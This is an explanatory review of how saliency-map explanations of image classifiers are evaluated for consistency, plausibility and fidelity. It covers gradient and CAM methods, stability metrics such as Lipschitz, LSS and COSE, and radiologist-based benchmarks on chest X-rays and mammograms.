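# Consistency and plausibility in visual explanations of image classifiers

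## What a saliency map is and what it can be checked against

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns a score for each label on a fixed list, such as "bird" or "tumour". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which turn pixels into scores using millions of internal numbers (weights) set during training. Nobody can read the reason for a particular score off the weights, so people usually try to explain it afterwards with a saliency map, or heatmap. This is an image-sized grid of values, each of which estimates how much one pixel or region mattered to the model's output. Software typically colours the high values red and the low ones blue, and lays them over the picture. Most saliency maps are post-hoc explanations, meaning that they are calculated separately after the model has been trained and don't change it.

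*Evaluating Explainability* (2026), a study by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), uses synthetic mammograms, which are computer-generated breast X-rays in which the exact position of any lesion is known. When a neural network reports a lesion in one of these images, a second program produces a heatmap. (Strictly, the network is a detector, which locates what it finds as well as naming it.) If the hottest patch sits on the lesion, a radiologist will be inclined to think that the network found it for the right reason. But lowering the X-ray dose a little makes the image slightly grainier, and when the heatmap is computed again, the network may well give the same answer while the hottest patch moves somewhere else.

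A saliency map should change little when the image barely changes, and it should mark what a sensible person would mark. The FDA researchers put steadiness first and agreement with people second. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026), a review of 362 publications that propose ways of scoring explanations, starts from a different requirement, that the map reflect what the model actually did. A map could be steady and sensible and still have nothing to do with the model, and how easily that happens depends partly on how the map was made.

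### How the maps are made

*Computing and evaluating saliency maps for image classification* (Gomez and Mouchère, 2023) sorts post-hoc methods into three families: those that pass information back from the output to the pixels, those that combine the network's internal feature maps, and those that alter the image and measure how the score changes.

The simplest method in the first family is the "vanilla" gradient. If S(x) is the score the model gives a class for image x, the map is the derivative ∂S/∂x, which measures how fast the score would change if each pixel changed by a tiny amount. These maps tend to look like static because the derivative can change sharply between nearly identical images. To reduce this, SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image N times, computes a map for each noisy copy and averages the N maps.

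Integrated Gradients addresses a different weakness. Once a network is confident, a small change to a decisive pixel may hardly move the score, so the plain gradient there is close to zero. The method therefore starts from a baseline image x̄, often all black, and moves gradually to the real image, adding up gradients along the way:

(x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

The resulting scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the image and its output on the baseline. But because of the factor in front, a pixel as black as the baseline gets a score of zero however the model uses it, so the outline of the original picture tends to appear in the map.

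Class activation maps, the second family, belong to convolutional networks. These networks turn an image into a stack of small grids, or feature maps, each of which registers where some learned pattern occurs. A class activation map is a weighted sum of the grids in the last such layer, stretched back to the size of the image. The methods differ in where they get the weights:

- Grad-CAM takes the gradient of the class score with respect to each grid and averages it into a single weight.
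- Ablation-CAM removes the grids from the calculation one at a time and uses the drop in the class score.
- Eigen-CAM computes the main principal component of the grids, roughly the spatial pattern that accounts for most of the variation among them. No class score enters the calculation, so the map shows where the network is active rather than why it chose this label.

All three produce soft blobs because the grids are coarse. ResNet-50, a common network, ends in 7 × 7 grids for a 224 × 224 pixel image, so each cell corresponds to a block of 32 × 32 pixels.

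Perturbation methods need no access to the inside of the model, so they work on any classifier. Occlusion slides a blank square across the image and records how far the model's score falls at each position. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) divides the image into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and greys out random selections of them. It then fits a linear formula that predicts the model's score from which patches were visible, and uses the coefficients as the map. LIME is slow, with Gomez and Mouchère giving a figure of 15,000 model runs per image. Because it selects patches at random, it can also produce different maps for the same image.

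### Three comparisons and their many names

A consistency check compares a saliency map with the one that the same method gives for a slightly changed copy of the image. A plausibility check compares the map with human data, usually an outline or box drawn by an expert, or a record of where viewers looked. A fidelity check compares it with the model, to test whether the marked regions are the ones the model used. The FDA researchers add usefulness, which is whether the explanation helps someone do the task better or faster. Only a study with human users can settle that.

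The literature has no common vocabulary for these properties. *On the stability, correctness and plausibility of visual explanation methods* (Xu-Darme, Benois-Pineau and colleagues, 2023) uses "stability" and "correctness" where *Evaluating Explainability* uses "consistency" and "fidelity". The table gathers the names that these papers and the two reviews use or list.

| Comparison | Term | Other names for it |
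|---|---|---|
| Map against the map of a slightly changed image | Consistency | Stability, robustness, continuity, sensitivity |
| Map against human judgement | Plausibility | Coherence, localization, comprehensibility |
| Map against what the model used | Fidelity | Faithfulness, correctness, truthfulness, reliability |

The clash over "consistency" can cause confusion. Dembinsky and colleagues use "continuity" for similar maps on similar images and keep "consistency" for whether a method gives the same map when run twice on the same image. The plain gradient passes that test trivially because it involves no randomness. It may still do badly on consistency in the FDA researchers' sense, which is the more common concern and the one that matters for the mammogram. Fidelity is also ambiguous, because a map could mark only regions that the model used and yet leave out half of them. Some writers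 therefore separate correctness from completeness. Dembinsky and colleagues treat the two as one property, arguing that either failure misrepresents the model.

### Measuring agreement

Consistency and plausibility both require a number for how alike two grids are, and the same handful of measures serves for both.

Intersection over union (IoU) compares two regions, so an evaluator first picks a cut-off and keeps only the pixels that score above it. The IoU is the area the two regions share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose a lesion fills a square of 20 × 20 pixels and the hot region is a square of the same size, 10 pixels too far to the right. They share 200 pixels and together cover 600, so the IoU is 0.33. If the hot region is instead a 40 × 40 square that contains the whole lesion, they share 400 pixels and together cover 1,600, so the IoU is 0.25. The second map scores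 lower although the first misses half the lesion. A higher cut-off would shrink the larger region and might reverse the result without any change to the underlying map, so an IoU is hard to interpret unless the cut-off is reported with it.

The remaining measures work on the scores themselves. Mean squared error is the average squared difference between the two maps, pixel by pixel, and lower is better. Pearson correlation measures how closely the scores in one map follow a straight-line relation to those in the other, and Spearman correlation does the same for their ranks. For example, if four pixels have scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in one map and 1, 2, 3 and 10 in the other, the Spearman correlation is 1 because the order is identical, but the Pearson correlation is 0.89. The mean squared error is 9, which means little unless both maps are on a common scale.

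The structural similarity index (SSIM) comes from research on image quality. It goes through the two maps window by window and compares their average level, their contrast and their pattern. For windows a and b, with means μ, variances σ² and covariance σ_ab, it equals

(2μ_a μ_b + c₁)(2σ_ab + c₂) / ((μ_a² + μ_b² + c₁)(σ_a² + σ_b² + c₂))

where c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical maps score 1. Unlike the correlations, which would not notice if the same shuffle rearranged the pixels of both maps, SSIM depends on which pixels are neighbours.

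### Testing a map against the model

Fidelity is harder to measure than consistency or plausibility. Consistency can be checked against a second map and plausibility against an expert's outline, but nobody has a picture of what the model used, so tests of fidelity are indirect.

Deletion is the most intuitive of these tests. The evaluator ranks the image's regions by their score in the map and blacks them out one at a time, highest first, rerunning the model after each step until the whole image is black. The evaluator then plots the class score against the share of the image removed. If the map marked what the model relied on, the class score drops sharply early on and the area under the curve is small. Insertion starts from a blurred image and restores the top-ranked regions first, so a large area is good.

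A half-blackened photograph resembles nothing in the training data. Xu-Darme and colleagues measured how far deleting pixels moves an image from the original. In one example, blacking out half the pixels moved it by about 58,000 units of Euclidean distance, while they treat 250 as the limit of the image's immediate neighbourhood. The model's reaction at that distance may reveal little about its decision on the original. Deletion also makes a correct map look wrong when two regions each suffice for the decision, because removing only one of them changes nothing.

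Fidelity tests also disagree with one another. The Average Drop test multiplies the image by the map, so that unmarked areas go dark, and counts a small fall in the class score as a success. Xu-Darme and colleagues ran it on 50 images, along with deletion, another fidelity test. They included a dummy method called Fake-CAM, whose map is blank in the top-left corner and at its maximum everywhere else, regardless of image or model. Fake-CAM had the best Average Drop of the nine methods they tried, because its map hides so little of the image that the class score barely falls, but it had the worst deletion score. Gomez and Mouchère compared a larger set of fidelity tests on 100 random images and also found only limited agreement.

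A second approach changes the model instead of the image. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained networks with random values, starting with the layer nearest the output and continuing until every layer was random. They recomputed the maps at each stage. A map that looks the same afterwards cannot have depended on what the network had learned. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, as they should. The maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, did not change, and neither did those from its combination with Grad-CAM. These maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines without a trained model.

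The result for Integrated Gradients depended on the measure. After several stages of randomisation, a viewer could still make out the bird in the picture, and the Spearman correlation between the old and new maps stayed high when Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs of the scores. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers. Most of this is probably because the input image shows through in the maps.

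"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also tests saliency methods by shuffling the labels in the training data. It trains a network until it has memorised more than 95% of the shuffled examples, then compares its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. The network trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance on new images. Even so, its Guided Backpropagation maps gave positive scores to most of the handwritten digit, about where a person would expect them.

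Weight randomisation has since become a routine test, but a pass is easy to overinterpret. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to an image classifier called HiT, finds that the maps change a great deal, and takes this as a sign that the marked regions are what the model sees. The test doesn't support that conclusion because, as Xu-Darme and colleagues point out, a method can be sensitive to the weights and still misdescribe the model; one that scrambled its output according to the weights would pass. Failing the test is more informative than passing it, though perhaps less damning than it first seemed. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that methods which fail are inadequate for tasks such as finding outliers in data, but Gomez and Mouchère cite later work in which Guided Backpropagation was effective at detecting anomalies in images.

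The clearest test applies the saliency method to a model whose reasoning is known beforehand, such as a small decision tree, and checks whether the method recovers that reasoning. The result only shows how well the method works on that model, so someone deciding whether to believe a particular network's heatmap of a particular mammogram still has to rely on indirect tests.

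## Consistency: how much a map may change when the image barely does

Deciding which two maps should match is the hard part of a consistency test, because researchers use "consistency" and its synonyms for several different kinds of pairs.

### Which maps ought to match

Evaluators most often compare the map of an image with the map of the same image plus a little noise. The two maps should agree pixel by pixel, as long as the model gives both images the same label. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) added random noise of up to 0.05 per pixel to an image, and the network mislabelled about half of the noisy copies. At 0.06 it mislabelled 85%, although the copies still resembled the original. An evaluator who doesn't check the labels will therefore compare explanations of two different decisions.

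Shifts and rotations need a different comparison. If the bird in a photograph moves 40 pixels to the right, the highlighted patch should move with it, a property called equivariance. A map that stayed in place would be wrong, but it would score as perfectly consistent in a pixel-by-pixel comparison. The evaluator therefore has to undo the shift or rotation on the second map before comparing the two.

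A third pair comes from running the same method twice on the same image and model, which matters for LIME and other methods that sample randomly. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2026) ran each method 50 times per input, on 50 inputs from each of four datasets of tabular records, so every feature has a spread of 50 scores. The distance between two features is 1 minus the IoU of their spreads. Two bell-shaped spreads whose centres are two standard deviations apart have a distance of 0.81. A ranking is "k-stable" if the top k features are all at least a chosen distance apart.

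SHAP credits each feature with its average contribution over many combinations of the others. On random forests, its k was at least as high as LIME's for 74% to 100% of the inputs, depending on the dataset. But a low k can also mean that several features really matter equally. When Conti and colleagues drew the true importances in artificial data from a narrower range, k fell. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph often matter almost equally, so the measure would probably be of little use on images unless applied to superpixels.

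The last pair comes from two models trained separately on the same data. Many different models can fit a dataset about equally well, which researchers call the Rashomon effect. *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (2023) compares the explanations of models with extremely similar outputs, and warns that replacing one such model with another could reduce users' trust if they expect explanations to stay the same. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compares image explanations by measuring how much the highest-scoring 5% to 25% of pixels overlap between separately trained networks. If one network has learned to recognise birds by the beak and another by the wing, faithful maps of the two must differ, so a mismatch isn't necessarily a fault in the maps.

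*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) uses "stability" in another sense. In this paper, an explanation is a selection of features, and it is stable if adding a few more features rarely changes the model's prediction. This definition doesn't involve comparing two maps, and the property is closer to fidelity than to consistency.

### Early evidence of fragility

Much of the concern about noise goes back to Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*. They took 512 photographs that a network had classified correctly and moved every pixel up or down at random by 8 brightness levels, a change that is hard to see. On average, fewer than 30% of a map's 1,000 highest-scoring pixels were still in the top 1,000 afterwards. This was true of maps from plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which traces differences from a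 reference image back through the network.

That figure probably overstates how different the maps looked. A thousand pixels is about 2% of a 224 × 224 photograph, and an appendix to the paper reports that random noise did not substantially change the overall shape of the maps. Deliberate changes did alter that shape. Ghorbani and colleagues changed each image in up to 300 small steps, choosing each step to change the map as much as possible, while keeping every pixel within the same 8 levels and the label unchanged. In one photograph of a trailer truck, they moved the hot region from the truck to a cloud above it. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to manipulate, but it was still quite vulnerable.

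In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) made an almost invisible change to a photograph of a bull mastiff. The network's probability for that breed fell only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the gradient map looked remarkably different. When they added noise to handwritten digits, the maps from LIME and occlusion sometimes changed dramatically while the class probability hardly moved. Gradient-based maps were generally more stable, though none of the methods was very stable.

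Ghorbani and colleagues did not conclude that the map methods were broken. A gradient map may correctly measure the network's sensitivity at the image both before and after the change. If so, the two maps differ because the sensitivities differ. Later research largely agreed, at least about gradients. The tutorial *Robust Explainability* (2021) cites work attributing the problem to networks whose decision boundaries are not smooth.

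When the network causes the inconsistency, training it differently can help. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) finds that the Integrated Gradients maps of ordinarily trained networks are very fragile, and that training a network to keep its maps steady makes them much less so. *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2024) reports a similar improvement in plain gradient maps from adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered to provoke mistakes. These methods don't help someone who has to explain a finished network, and they don't remove the variation that LIME's random sampling introduces.

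### The Lipschitz measure and its flaw

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola turned the idea of fragility into a number. Write s(x) for the map of image x, and ‖·‖ for the ordinary length of a list of numbers (the square root of the sum of their squares). The measure is

L(x) = max ‖s(x) − s(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over all x′ within a small distance ε of x

This measure is the largest change in the map per unit of change in the image, among all images close to the original. Mathematicians call a function with a limit on this ratio Lipschitz continuous, hence the name. The comparison is restricted to close images because nobody expects two unrelated photographs to have similar maps.

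In practice the evaluator has to search for the worst neighbour and may not find it. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola allowed 200 evaluations per image for most methods but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slow. A shorter search tends to make a method look more consistent, yet LIME still did badly on the handwritten digits.

No value of L counts as good either, because doubling every score in a map doubles L without changing the picture a viewer sees. A related measure, Max-Sensitivity, deals with this by first scaling every map to the same length. As *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) describes it, the evaluator then takes the largest change in the map over 50 slightly altered images, without dividing by the change in the image.

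The deeper problem is that correct maps can differ greatly between nearly identical images. Suppose an image has two pixels and the model's score is ten times the value of the brighter one. For the image (0.50, 0.49), the score is 5.0 and only the first pixel affects it, so the gradient map is (10, 0). For the image (0.49, 0.50), the score is still 5.0, but the map is (0, 10). The images are 0.014 apart and the maps are 14.1 apart, so L is at least 1,000 even though both maps are exactly right.

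If we replace the gradient with a method that returns (1, 1) for every image, the map never changes, so L is 0, the best possible score. Xu-Darme and colleagues make this objection with Fake-CAM, a fixed dummy map that always scores 0. A correct method applied to an unstable model can therefore score worse than one that doesn't use the model at all.

Whether a map should be steadier than the model it explains depends partly on what the map is for. Someone debugging the model wants to see everything that influenced the output, including erratic influences. But someone trying to learn about the subject itself, such as which features of a lesion suggest cancer, would rather see only what the model relies on for the image and all those close to it. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, who raise this question, argue that the map may need to be steadier than the model for this second purpose.

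SmoothGrad fits the second purpose. In the two-pixel example, averaging over noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives roughly (5.3, 4.7) for the first image and (4.7, 5.3) for the second, and the ratio of the change in the map to the change in the image falls from 1,000 to about 56. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that SmoothGrad maps always have a Lipschitz limit, which tightens as the noise increases and loosens as the model's gradients get steeper. However, the smoothed map for the first image marks both pixels almost equally, even though a tiny change to the second pixel would not affect the score.

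### Why gradient maps jump

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, derive a limit on how far a gradient map can move. They use the simplest possible network, which multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through an activation function H:

f(x) = H(w·x)

Here w is the list of weights and w·x is the weighted sum. The gradient map is the slope of H at that sum, multiplied by the weights:

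s(x) = H′(w·x) w

If the image changes from x to x′, only the slope changes, since the weights are fixed. So the distance between the two maps is

‖s(x′) − s(x)‖ = |H′(w·x′) − H′(w·x)| × ‖w‖

By the mean-value theorem, the difference between the two slopes equals the curvature H″ at some point in between, multiplied by the change in the weighted sum. That change is w·(x′ − x), and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it can't exceed ‖w‖ × ‖x′ − x‖. Putting the pieces together gives

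‖s(x′) − s(x)‖ ≤ max|H″| × ‖w‖² × ‖x′ − x‖

The weights enter twice, once because they make the weighted sum react to the image and once because they appear in the map itself.

Suppose H is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve whose curvature never exceeds 0.096, and the weights are (3, 4), so ‖w‖ is 5. Moving an image whose weighted sum is 1 a distance of 0.2 in the direction of the weights raises the sum to 2. The slope of the sigmoid drops from 0.197 to 0.105, and the map changes from (0.59, 0.79) to (0.31, 0.42). The maps are 0.46 apart, just under the limit of 0.096 × 25 × 0.2 = 0.48. Doubling the weights would quadruple the limit.

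The number of pixels also affects how much a map can change. Ghorbani and colleagues had analysed the same kind of one-layer model and found that changes too small to notice can add up if every pixel moves in the direction set by the sign of its weight. With equal weights and ‖w‖ fixed at 1, changing every pixel by ε moves the weighted sum by ε times the square root of the number of inputs, which is 55ε for a 32 × 32 colour image and 388ε, seven times as much, for a 224 × 224 one. Consistent with this, they found the maps of large photographs more fragile than those of 32 × 32 images, although they used a different network for each size.

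This derivation explains only part of how a map can change. In a one-layer model the map is a multiple of w, so it can fade or brighten but the ranking of the pixels stays the same. In the sigmoid example, software that scales the colours to the hottest pixel would draw the same picture twice. The hot patch can move only if the network has several units with different weights, and some take over from others as the image changes. This happens in the two-pixel model, where the gradient switches abruptly from one pixel to the other when the two are equally bright. The curvature there is infinite, so the formula puts no limit on how much the map can change. The same is true at the kink in ReLU, a common activation function that outputs zero for negative sums and leaves positive ones unchanged.

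Bhusal and colleagues derive a similar limit for Integrated Gradients. It has an additional term for the slope of the activation, and its curvature term grows with the distance between the image and the baseline. They describe this dependence on distance as benign, but a mid-grey 224 × 224 photograph with values between 0 and 1 lies about 194 units from an all-black baseline, so the limit may be too loose to be of much use for real images. They use the analysis mainly as a reason to change how the network is trained, rather than how the map is made.

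### Relative stability: dividing by the change in output

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, argue that an explanation should change where the model's behaviour changes. The Lipschitz measure ignores this because it divides by the change in the input. Their remedy, relative output stability, divides by the change in the model's logits, which are the raw class scores before conversion to probabilities. An evaluator computes it as follows:

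1. Make slightly altered copies of the input (they made 50) and keep those that get the same label.
2. Compute the map of each copy, and express the change in each feature's score as a fraction of its original score.
3. Take the length of this list of fractions and divide it by the length of the change in the logits. If the logits barely moved, divide by a small fixed number instead.
4. Report the largest result, so that a high value means an unstable explanation.

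Suppose the fractional change in the map has a length of 0.4. If the logits changed by 0.5, the ratio of the two is 0.8, which is a mild response to a real change in the model's output. If the logits changed by only 0.01, the ratio is 40.

Agarwal and colleagues also define a version that divides by the change in the network's internal representation, meaning its activity in a hidden layer. This version covers cases where the network gives the same label but computes it differently. They tested the measures on records of credit applicants, criminal defendants and adults' incomes, but not on images, and found that SmoothGrad gave the most stable explanations, ahead of the other methods by 12.7% on average.

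The second step would be difficult to apply to images, because a fractional change is undefined wherever the original score is zero. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives every black pixel a score of zero, so the evaluator would have to add a small constant, and the result could depend heavily on the constant chosen.

Relative stability also leaves half of the original flaw in place. A constant map still has a change of zero, so its ratio is zero and Fake-CAM would still get a perfect score. Correct maps of an unstable model do better than before only if the instability shows up in the output. In the two-pixel example, the model outputs 5.0 both times but for different reasons, which the logits can't show. The gradient map switches completely, so this correct map looks even worse than it did on the Lipschitz measure.

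Kiourti and colleagues' measure has the same limitation. They count two images as similar only if both the images and their logits for the predicted class are close, then average the distance between the maps. To find such images, they train a separate image generator for every picture they test. But they deliberately allow a large gap between the logits, so the logit requirement may be little stricter than requiring the same label, and the two-pixel images would meet it however strict it was. Output-side stability and stability under noise can even change in opposite directions, as they did when Bhusal and colleagues used adversarial training.

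### Local Surrogate Stability: comparing predictions at the midpoint

Xu-Darme and colleagues start from a similar principle, that similar model behaviour should get similar explanations, but they test it differently. They treat the map as a small model in its own right. If the scores in the map are slopes, they can predict the output for any nearby image z:

E(z) = g(x) + s(x)·(z − x)

where g(x) is the model's logit for the class it chose. This simple stand-in for the model is a local surrogate. To measure Local Surrogate Stability (LSS), the evaluator takes a nearby image x′ and builds a second surrogate from its map. Both surrogates then predict the output at the midpoint between x and x′. The evaluator divides the gap between the two predictions by the distance between the images, repeats this for other neighbours and keeps the largest value. Lower is better.

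In the two-pixel example, the midpoint is (0.495, 0.495). The first gradient map predicts 5.0 − 10 × 0.005 = 4.95, and the second also predicts 4.95. The gap is zero even though the maps are completely different.

The constant map (1, 1) does worse. From the original image it predicts a midpoint score of 5.005, and from the neighbour (0.51, 0.49), whose score is 5.1, it predicts 5.095. The gap of 0.09, divided by a distance of 0.01, gives 9. The gradient maps both predict 5.05, which is correct. Some other neighbours give the gradient a worse result, up to about 7, so its advantage on LSS is modest. But the Lipschitz measure ranked the constant map first by a huge margin, and LSS reverses that order. The same reversal occurred in Xu-Darme and colleagues' trial, where their two dummy methods scored perfectly on the Lipschitz measure and came last on LSS.

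It is less clear that LSS measures stability. Written out, the gap at the midpoint equals

|½(s(x) + s(x′))·(x′ − x) − (g(x′) − g(x))|

which is the error made by using the average of the two maps to predict how the output changes between the images. Nothing in this expression requires the two maps to be alike. That makes LSS close to a test of fidelity, and it fits with Xu-Darme and colleagues' finding that LSS ranked seven real methods in exactly the same order as two of their measures of correctness. LSS also takes the scores literally as slopes. That suits plain gradients, but a Grad-CAM map isn't meant to be read that way, and multiplying it by ten would change its LSS without changing the heatmap on the screen.

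Any measure based on the worst neighbour also depends on how the evaluator looks for neighbours. Xu-Darme and colleagues chose neighbours in two ways, by sampling at random and by searching for images that lowered the model's score. Across the seven methods, average Lipschitz scores from the two procedures had a correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.83 for LSS. With only seven methods, this difference at most suggests that LSS depends less on how neighbours are chosen.

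### COSE: requiring the map to change as well

A simpler way to catch a constant map is to check that it changes when it should. In *COSE*, Daroya, Sun and Maji (2023) score each method on both consistency and sensitivity. To measure consistency, they alter an image without changing its label and compare the old and new maps using SSIM. Some alterations affect colour and sharpness. Others flip, shift or rotate the image, and for these they reverse the operation on the new map before comparing. They used the same kinds of alteration in training, so the altered images should resemble the model's training data.

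Sensitivity is 1 minus the SSIM when the model's label changes. Sometimes altering the image causes that change. In other cases, Daroya and colleagues keep the image fixed and compare the finished model with versions saved earlier in its training, which changes the model less than replacing its weights with random numbers.

COSE is the harmonic mean of the two scores:

COSE = 2 × consistency × sensitivity / (consistency + sensitivity)

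A method with a consistency of 0.9 and a sensitivity of 0.3 gets 0.45, well below the ordinary average of 0.6. A constant map has a consistency of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, so it gets 0.

Daroya and colleagues applied COSE to seven methods on five datasets, using both convolutional networks and transformers, which compare all parts of an image with one another. Grad-CAM had the highest COSE in 65% of the settings. It averaged 64.7%, slightly more than the 63.2% for BlurIG, a version of Integrated Gradients that starts from a blurred image. SmoothGrad averaged 57.9%. Agarwal and colleagues found SmoothGrad the most stable, but the two results don't necessarily conflict, because Agarwal and colleagues used tabular data and tiny amounts of noise and did not score sensitivity.

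On a dataset of 200 bird species, Grad-CAM scored only 44% with ResNet-50, while Integrated Gradients scored 60%. Daroya and colleagues suggest that Grad-CAM's large blobs hide the small details that separate one species from another. But the sensitivity test may also be too strict here. When a network's prediction changes from one bird to a similar one, both predictions may depend on the beak, and a correct map of the regions it used should then hardly change.

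Part of the problem is that COSE treats a change in the model as all or nothing, depending on the label. Tan's *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations* uses a graded comparison. Tan divides the image into small segments, hides random selections of them 5,000 times, and records how much the model's confidence and the map each change. Tan uses these records to estimate how sensitive the prediction and the map are to each segment, then calculates the Spearman correlation between the two sets of sensitivities. The test doesn't reward a map for never changing, or penalize it for changing when the prediction depends on the same segments. However, hiding many segments at once has the same weakness as the deletion test, so the result may be a poor guide to how the map behaves when the image barely changes.

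## Plausibility: agreement with what people judge relevant

An evaluator needs only the model and a few altered images to score a map's consistency, but scoring its plausibility also requires a record of what people consider relevant in the image. There are several kinds of record, and the same map can score well against one and badly against another.

### Kinds of reference annotation

An object mask is an outline of a whole object, such as a bird or an aeroplane. Many image datasets already include masks, so evaluators don't have to draw their own. But the people who drew them marked only where the object is, without indicating which parts identify it.

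Expert outlines and boxes are more specific because they mark the evidence for a diagnosis, but their quality varies. ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays, comes with 984 boxes around signs of disease. Qiu (2026) points out in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* that a single radiologist drew each box, after seeing the name of the finding.

Gaze maps record where people look. *Evaluating Explainability* recommends using them alongside outlines, since radiologists often examine the tissue around a lesion as well as the lesion. The viewers' task also matters. In MexCulture, a set of photographs of Mexican buildings, 284 images have gaze maps from people who were trying to identify the architectural style, which is also the classifier's task. SALICON uses mouse pointing instead of eye tracking, and its scenes contain several objects. Viewers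 may look at all of them, but an explanation map for one label should ignore the others.

The evaluator can also show people the map and ask how convincing it is. A rating needs no outline, and it can pick up problems that an overlap measure would miss. However, every new map needs new ratings, whereas an outline works for any number of maps. The rating also depends on what the viewer already believes about the task.

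The following example shows how much the reference matters. A photograph of a bird is divided into 100 equal cells. The bird covers 20 cells, including 4 for its head. A heatmap marks five cells equally strongly, the four on the head and one on the branch beside it. In an invented gaze map, viewers spend 50% of their time on the head, 30% on the rest of the bird and 20% on four cells of the branch, including the marked one. The similarity measure in the table scales each map so that its values add up to 1, then takes the smaller of the two values in each cell and adds these up.

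| Reference | What it treats as relevant | Score of the heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Object mask | All 20 cells of the bird | IoU = 4/21 = 0.19 |
| Expert outline | The head, which identifies the species | IoU = 4/5 = 0.80 |
| Gaze map | Wherever viewers looked | Similarity = 0.50 + 0.05 = 0.55 |
| Direct rating | Whatever the viewer expects | Perhaps 4 out of 5 from a birdwatcher, and 2 from someone who expects the whole bird |

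How methods rank on plausibility also depends on the measure. Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, scored seven methods for explaining transformers on MexCulture and SALICON, using four measures of plausibility. One of the methods, AttnLRP, passes relevance scores back from the output to the pixels. It tied for the best similarity on SALICON, at 0.716, but had the worst on MexCulture, at 0.551. On SALICON it also came last on a measure of how well a map's scores separate the places people looked at from the rest of the image, with 0.494, when guessing would get 0.5. A map can score well on similarity by roughly matching the overall shape, without picking out the exact spots that drew attention.

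The rankings did show some stability. RFEM-Class, which Ayyar and colleagues designed themselves, came first or tied for first on all four measures and both datasets, although its lead was often small compared with the variation between images.

### How far people agree

Two experts will outline the same lesion differently. Qiu compared two groups of radiologists who had marked the same findings on the same chest X-rays, following the same instructions. Across 1,294 findings, the median ratio of one group's outlined area to the other's was 0.682.

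This limits the IoU between them, because the area that two regions share can't be larger than the smaller region, and the area they cover together can't be smaller than the larger one. So their IoU can't exceed the smaller area divided by the larger, which is 0.68 for a pair with the median ratio. A program that reproduced one group's outline perfectly would score at most 0.68 against the other group's, and less if the outlines were also in slightly different places. A heatmap with an IoU of 0.6 might therefore be about as good as the reference can measure.

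The real disagreement is probably a little larger than these figures show, because Qiu's comparison leaves out 40 findings that only one group marked. There is also no reason to treat either group as correct, since the descriptions of the data mention no step in which the radiologists settled their differences.

When a dataset has only one box per finding, as ChestX-ray14 does, researchers cannot tell how much of a low score is due to the annotator rather than the heatmap. They can address this by having a second group of experts mark the same images and reporting that group's score next to the heatmap's.

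### The radiologist benchmark for chest X-rays

In 2022, Saporta and colleagues compared heatmaps with radiologists' judgments using CheXlocalize, a set of chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital with outlines of ten findings. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines. Three others independently outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each, and their agreement with the reference provided a human baseline for the heatmaps. The researchers tested seven saliency methods, including Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and occlusion, on ensembles of 30 networks.

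Saporta and colleagues scored the maps with IoU and with the more lenient hit rate (also called the pointing game), which counts a success whenever the hottest pixel falls inside the reference outline. To make the comparison fairer, they excluded findings that the networks had missed, since the radiologists knew which findings were present.

Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, but on average its IoU was 24.0% lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate was 29.4% lower. The gap was largest for lung lesions, where its IoU was 76.2% lower. Good classification did not guarantee good localisation. The networks recognised support devices such as tubes and pacemakers very well, but the heatmap's hottest pixel fell on the device only 35.5% of the time.

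For consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, Grad-CAM's IoU was 128.1% higher than the radiologists'. Consolidation often has no sharp edge, so the two groups of radiologists may have outlined it differently, and a large blob could then overlap the reference more than a careful outline would. The higher IoU therefore does not show that Grad-CAM locates consolidation better than a radiologist does. On hit rate, Grad-CAM did not significantly beat the radiologists for any finding.

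Saporta and colleagues found that Grad-CAM did worst on small findings and those with complex shapes. This is partly because the maps are coarse. Qiu turned heatmaps into boxes and compared them with the boxes in ChestX-ray14, which typically cover about 8% of the image. Plain class activation mapping (CAM), which weights the network's feature maps by the classifier's own final weights, produced boxes with a median area 5.92 times that of the radiologist's box. A box that size can't have an IoU above 1/5.92, or 0.17, even if it is centred correctly. Raising the heatmap cut-off from half to three-quarters of the map's range reduced the median to 1.45 times, so some of the apparent error came from the choice of cut-off.

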